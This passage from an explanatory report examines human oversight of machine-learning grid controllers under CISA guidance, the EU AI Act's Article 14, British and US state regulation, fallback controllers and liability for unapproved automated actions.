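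Grid companies may also acquire machine learning in the equipment they buy. According to CISA, suppliers increasingly build AI models into their devices, for example to predict grid frequency. The agencies want buyers to require a list of the AI components, a warning if the supplier finds that the software can act wrongly, and the ability to switch the AI features off. Without such terms, a grid company could be using a learned controller without knowing it.

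### What counts as a safety component in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main binding law on human oversight of AI in electricity supply. It imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply.

It is unclear whether a grid controller falls into this category. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A learned controller for fast frequency response could well qualify, since its failure might contribute to a blackout. But a recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water pressure monitoring and fire alarm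 control in data centres. A grid cannot function without frequency control, so a supplier could argue that such a controller falls outside the category. A court might well reject that argument, because recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not override it.

A learned classifier that blocks unsafe commands, like the one Hussain and colleagues tested, has only a safety function. A tool that only chooses the cheaper of two reserves probably has no safety function. This could have the awkward result that a learned safety check must meet the full set of duties while the learned controller it supervises is exempt.

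The Act also applies only to AI systems, and it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude some established optimisation methods from the definition. RTE's model-based congestion controller may therefore fall outside the Act even though it acts without approval. The law would then treat two controllers with the same power over the grid differently because of how their designers built them. People who see nothing new in AI object to this kind of distinction.

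### Article 14 and its dates

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
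- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The supplier must build in these possibilities or specify what the user must provide. The grid company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a failure seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the authorities must receive a report within two days.

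Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It requires human confirmation only for systems that identify individuals from biometric data, where two people must confirm the result. Suppliers of AI systems for electricity supply assess their own compliance, without an outside body. How good the oversight is will therefore depend heavily on which tests the supplier chooses to run and whether the grid company understands the results.

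These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for these systems. On that timetable, grid companies in December 2026 still have a year before they must comply. Most systems already in service when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. That gives companies some reason to install controllers early and may lead to disputes about whether retraining a neural network counts as a significant design change.

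### Britain and the American states

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In guidance on the ethical use of AI published in May 2025, the energy regulator Ofgem asks companies for clear accountability, staff with the right skills and an approach proportionate to the risk. The guidance supplements the companies' licence conditions and other existing law. The government also asks developers, in a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI from January 2025, to make human oversight possible and to design outputs that the responsible people can assess. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the principles that CISA published. Together, the British documents leave each company to choose between approval, a veto and advance limits, and to justify its choice.

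State regulators in the United States have mostly started by asking utilities what AI they use. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI every six months, with the first reports due within 60 days. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the commission sees the increasing use of AI as creating new risks to critical infrastructure.

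Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The order's definition of AI, as quoted by Utility Dive, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, this could include a conventional voltage optimiser. Such a broad definition is useful for an inventory, because the inventory would then show which systems send commands and which only advise, but it would be a poor basis for a rule requiring approval. The commission has not yet imposed any particular form of oversight, but it plans to use the reports to decide what regulation is needed.

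Other states have begun similar inquiries. In March, the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announced one that covers AI in daily plant operations and distribution systems. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to review whether AI helps to manage electric, gas and water systems (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). Their request goes further than New York's order in one respect, because it explicitly asks for the level of human oversight of each AI system (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). A statement that a person is in the loop would be a weak answer, and a regulator would learn more from the number of commands each reviewer handles in an hour, the time available for each and the share the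 reviewer rejects.

### What the texts accept when nobody can approve in time

NERC prefers that the operator have the final input, but this is impossible in a loop that acts within a second or even every five seconds. The white paper's warning about habitual clicking suggests that imitating approval would also be a mistake, for instance by asking the operator to confirm a whole day of future commands each morning. The operator would then be authorising the controller without examining any of its commands. NERC has long accepted suitable settings instead of approval in its standards for conventional equipment such as governors.

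The security agencies allow for this more explicitly. Where AI changes the logic that controls equipment, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to create a point where a person can intervene. For example, a learned controller could act freely while the voltage is between 118 and 124 volts, but have to hand over to a conventional controller and alert an operator outside that range. The conventional controller would handle the urgent response, and the operator would decide later whether the learned controller may resume.

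Article 14 also requires that people can override or reverse an output, which causes similar difficulty. Once a battery has injected power for half a second, an operator cannot take it back. The Act allows for this by making the measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and by requiring them "as appropriate and proportionate". A reasonable reading is that people must be able to stop a fast loop's controller between events, and that tests and technical limits must control the risk during an event. No court seems to have ruled on this.

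A stop button that only shuts down a grid controller can be dangerous. An industrial robot can safely stop moving, but if several hundred batteries stopped responding to frequency, the next power plant failure could lead to load shedding. The safe state for a grid controller is therefore usually a simpler controller that is already running or ready to start. A company can show that its stop button works only by testing the switch to that controller under load.

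### Who answers for an action nobody approved

Suppose a learned controller switches off forty capacitors at once, causing the voltage to collapse on several feeders and damaging a factory's equipment. The operator on shift did not approve the command and could not have stopped it.

Blaming the operator would be hard to justify unless the operator had ignored a warning or disabled a safeguard, yet the nearest person often gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes responsibility for a system they had little control over. An approval button makes this more likely because it leaves a record with the operator's name on it. Companies that want approval to make operators accountable should therefore give them enough time, information and authority to say no.

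The grid company is the most natural party to hold responsible, since it chose the controller, set its limits and gave it access to the equipment. NERC's penalties fall on the companies it registers. Mondaq leaves open whether a violation caused by AI carries the same liability as one caused by a person, but notes that companies face substantial penalties for unintentional as well as intentional violations. In setting penalties, NERC also considers a company's compliance programme, its history and whether it reported the violation itself. A company that had tested its controller and kept good records would be in a better position than one that had simply trusted the supplier, but it would be unwise to rely on blaming the software as a defence.

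The British power cut of August 2019 is a useful precedent, although it involved no machine learning. The controllers that wrongly shut down Hornsea's turbines used the manufacturer's settings, but the wind farm's owner, Orsted, agreed to pay £4.5 million to a fund run by Ofgem. The regulator dealt with the licence holder and left it to settle matters with its supplier.

A contract can still make suppliers liable for faulty software, although they commonly try to cap the amount. In the EU, a revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or damage to private property will be able to claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive would not help the factory in the example, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The factory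 would have to rely on its contract or on negligence law. A grid company that develops its own controller has no supplier to claim from, and under the AI Act it takes on the supplier's duties as well as the user's.

None of these parties can settle a dispute without knowing who or what sent the command. CISA therefore recommends that AI systems log their decisions under their own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary software. EE Power's *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove* argues that a utility will have to show what its AI systems do, how it logs this and who is accountable when they fail. For the forty capacitors, a useful log would contain the measurements the controller received, the software version, the limits in force and the name of whoever last changed them. The name may matter most, because it was a person who decided to let the controller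 switch forty capacitors at once.
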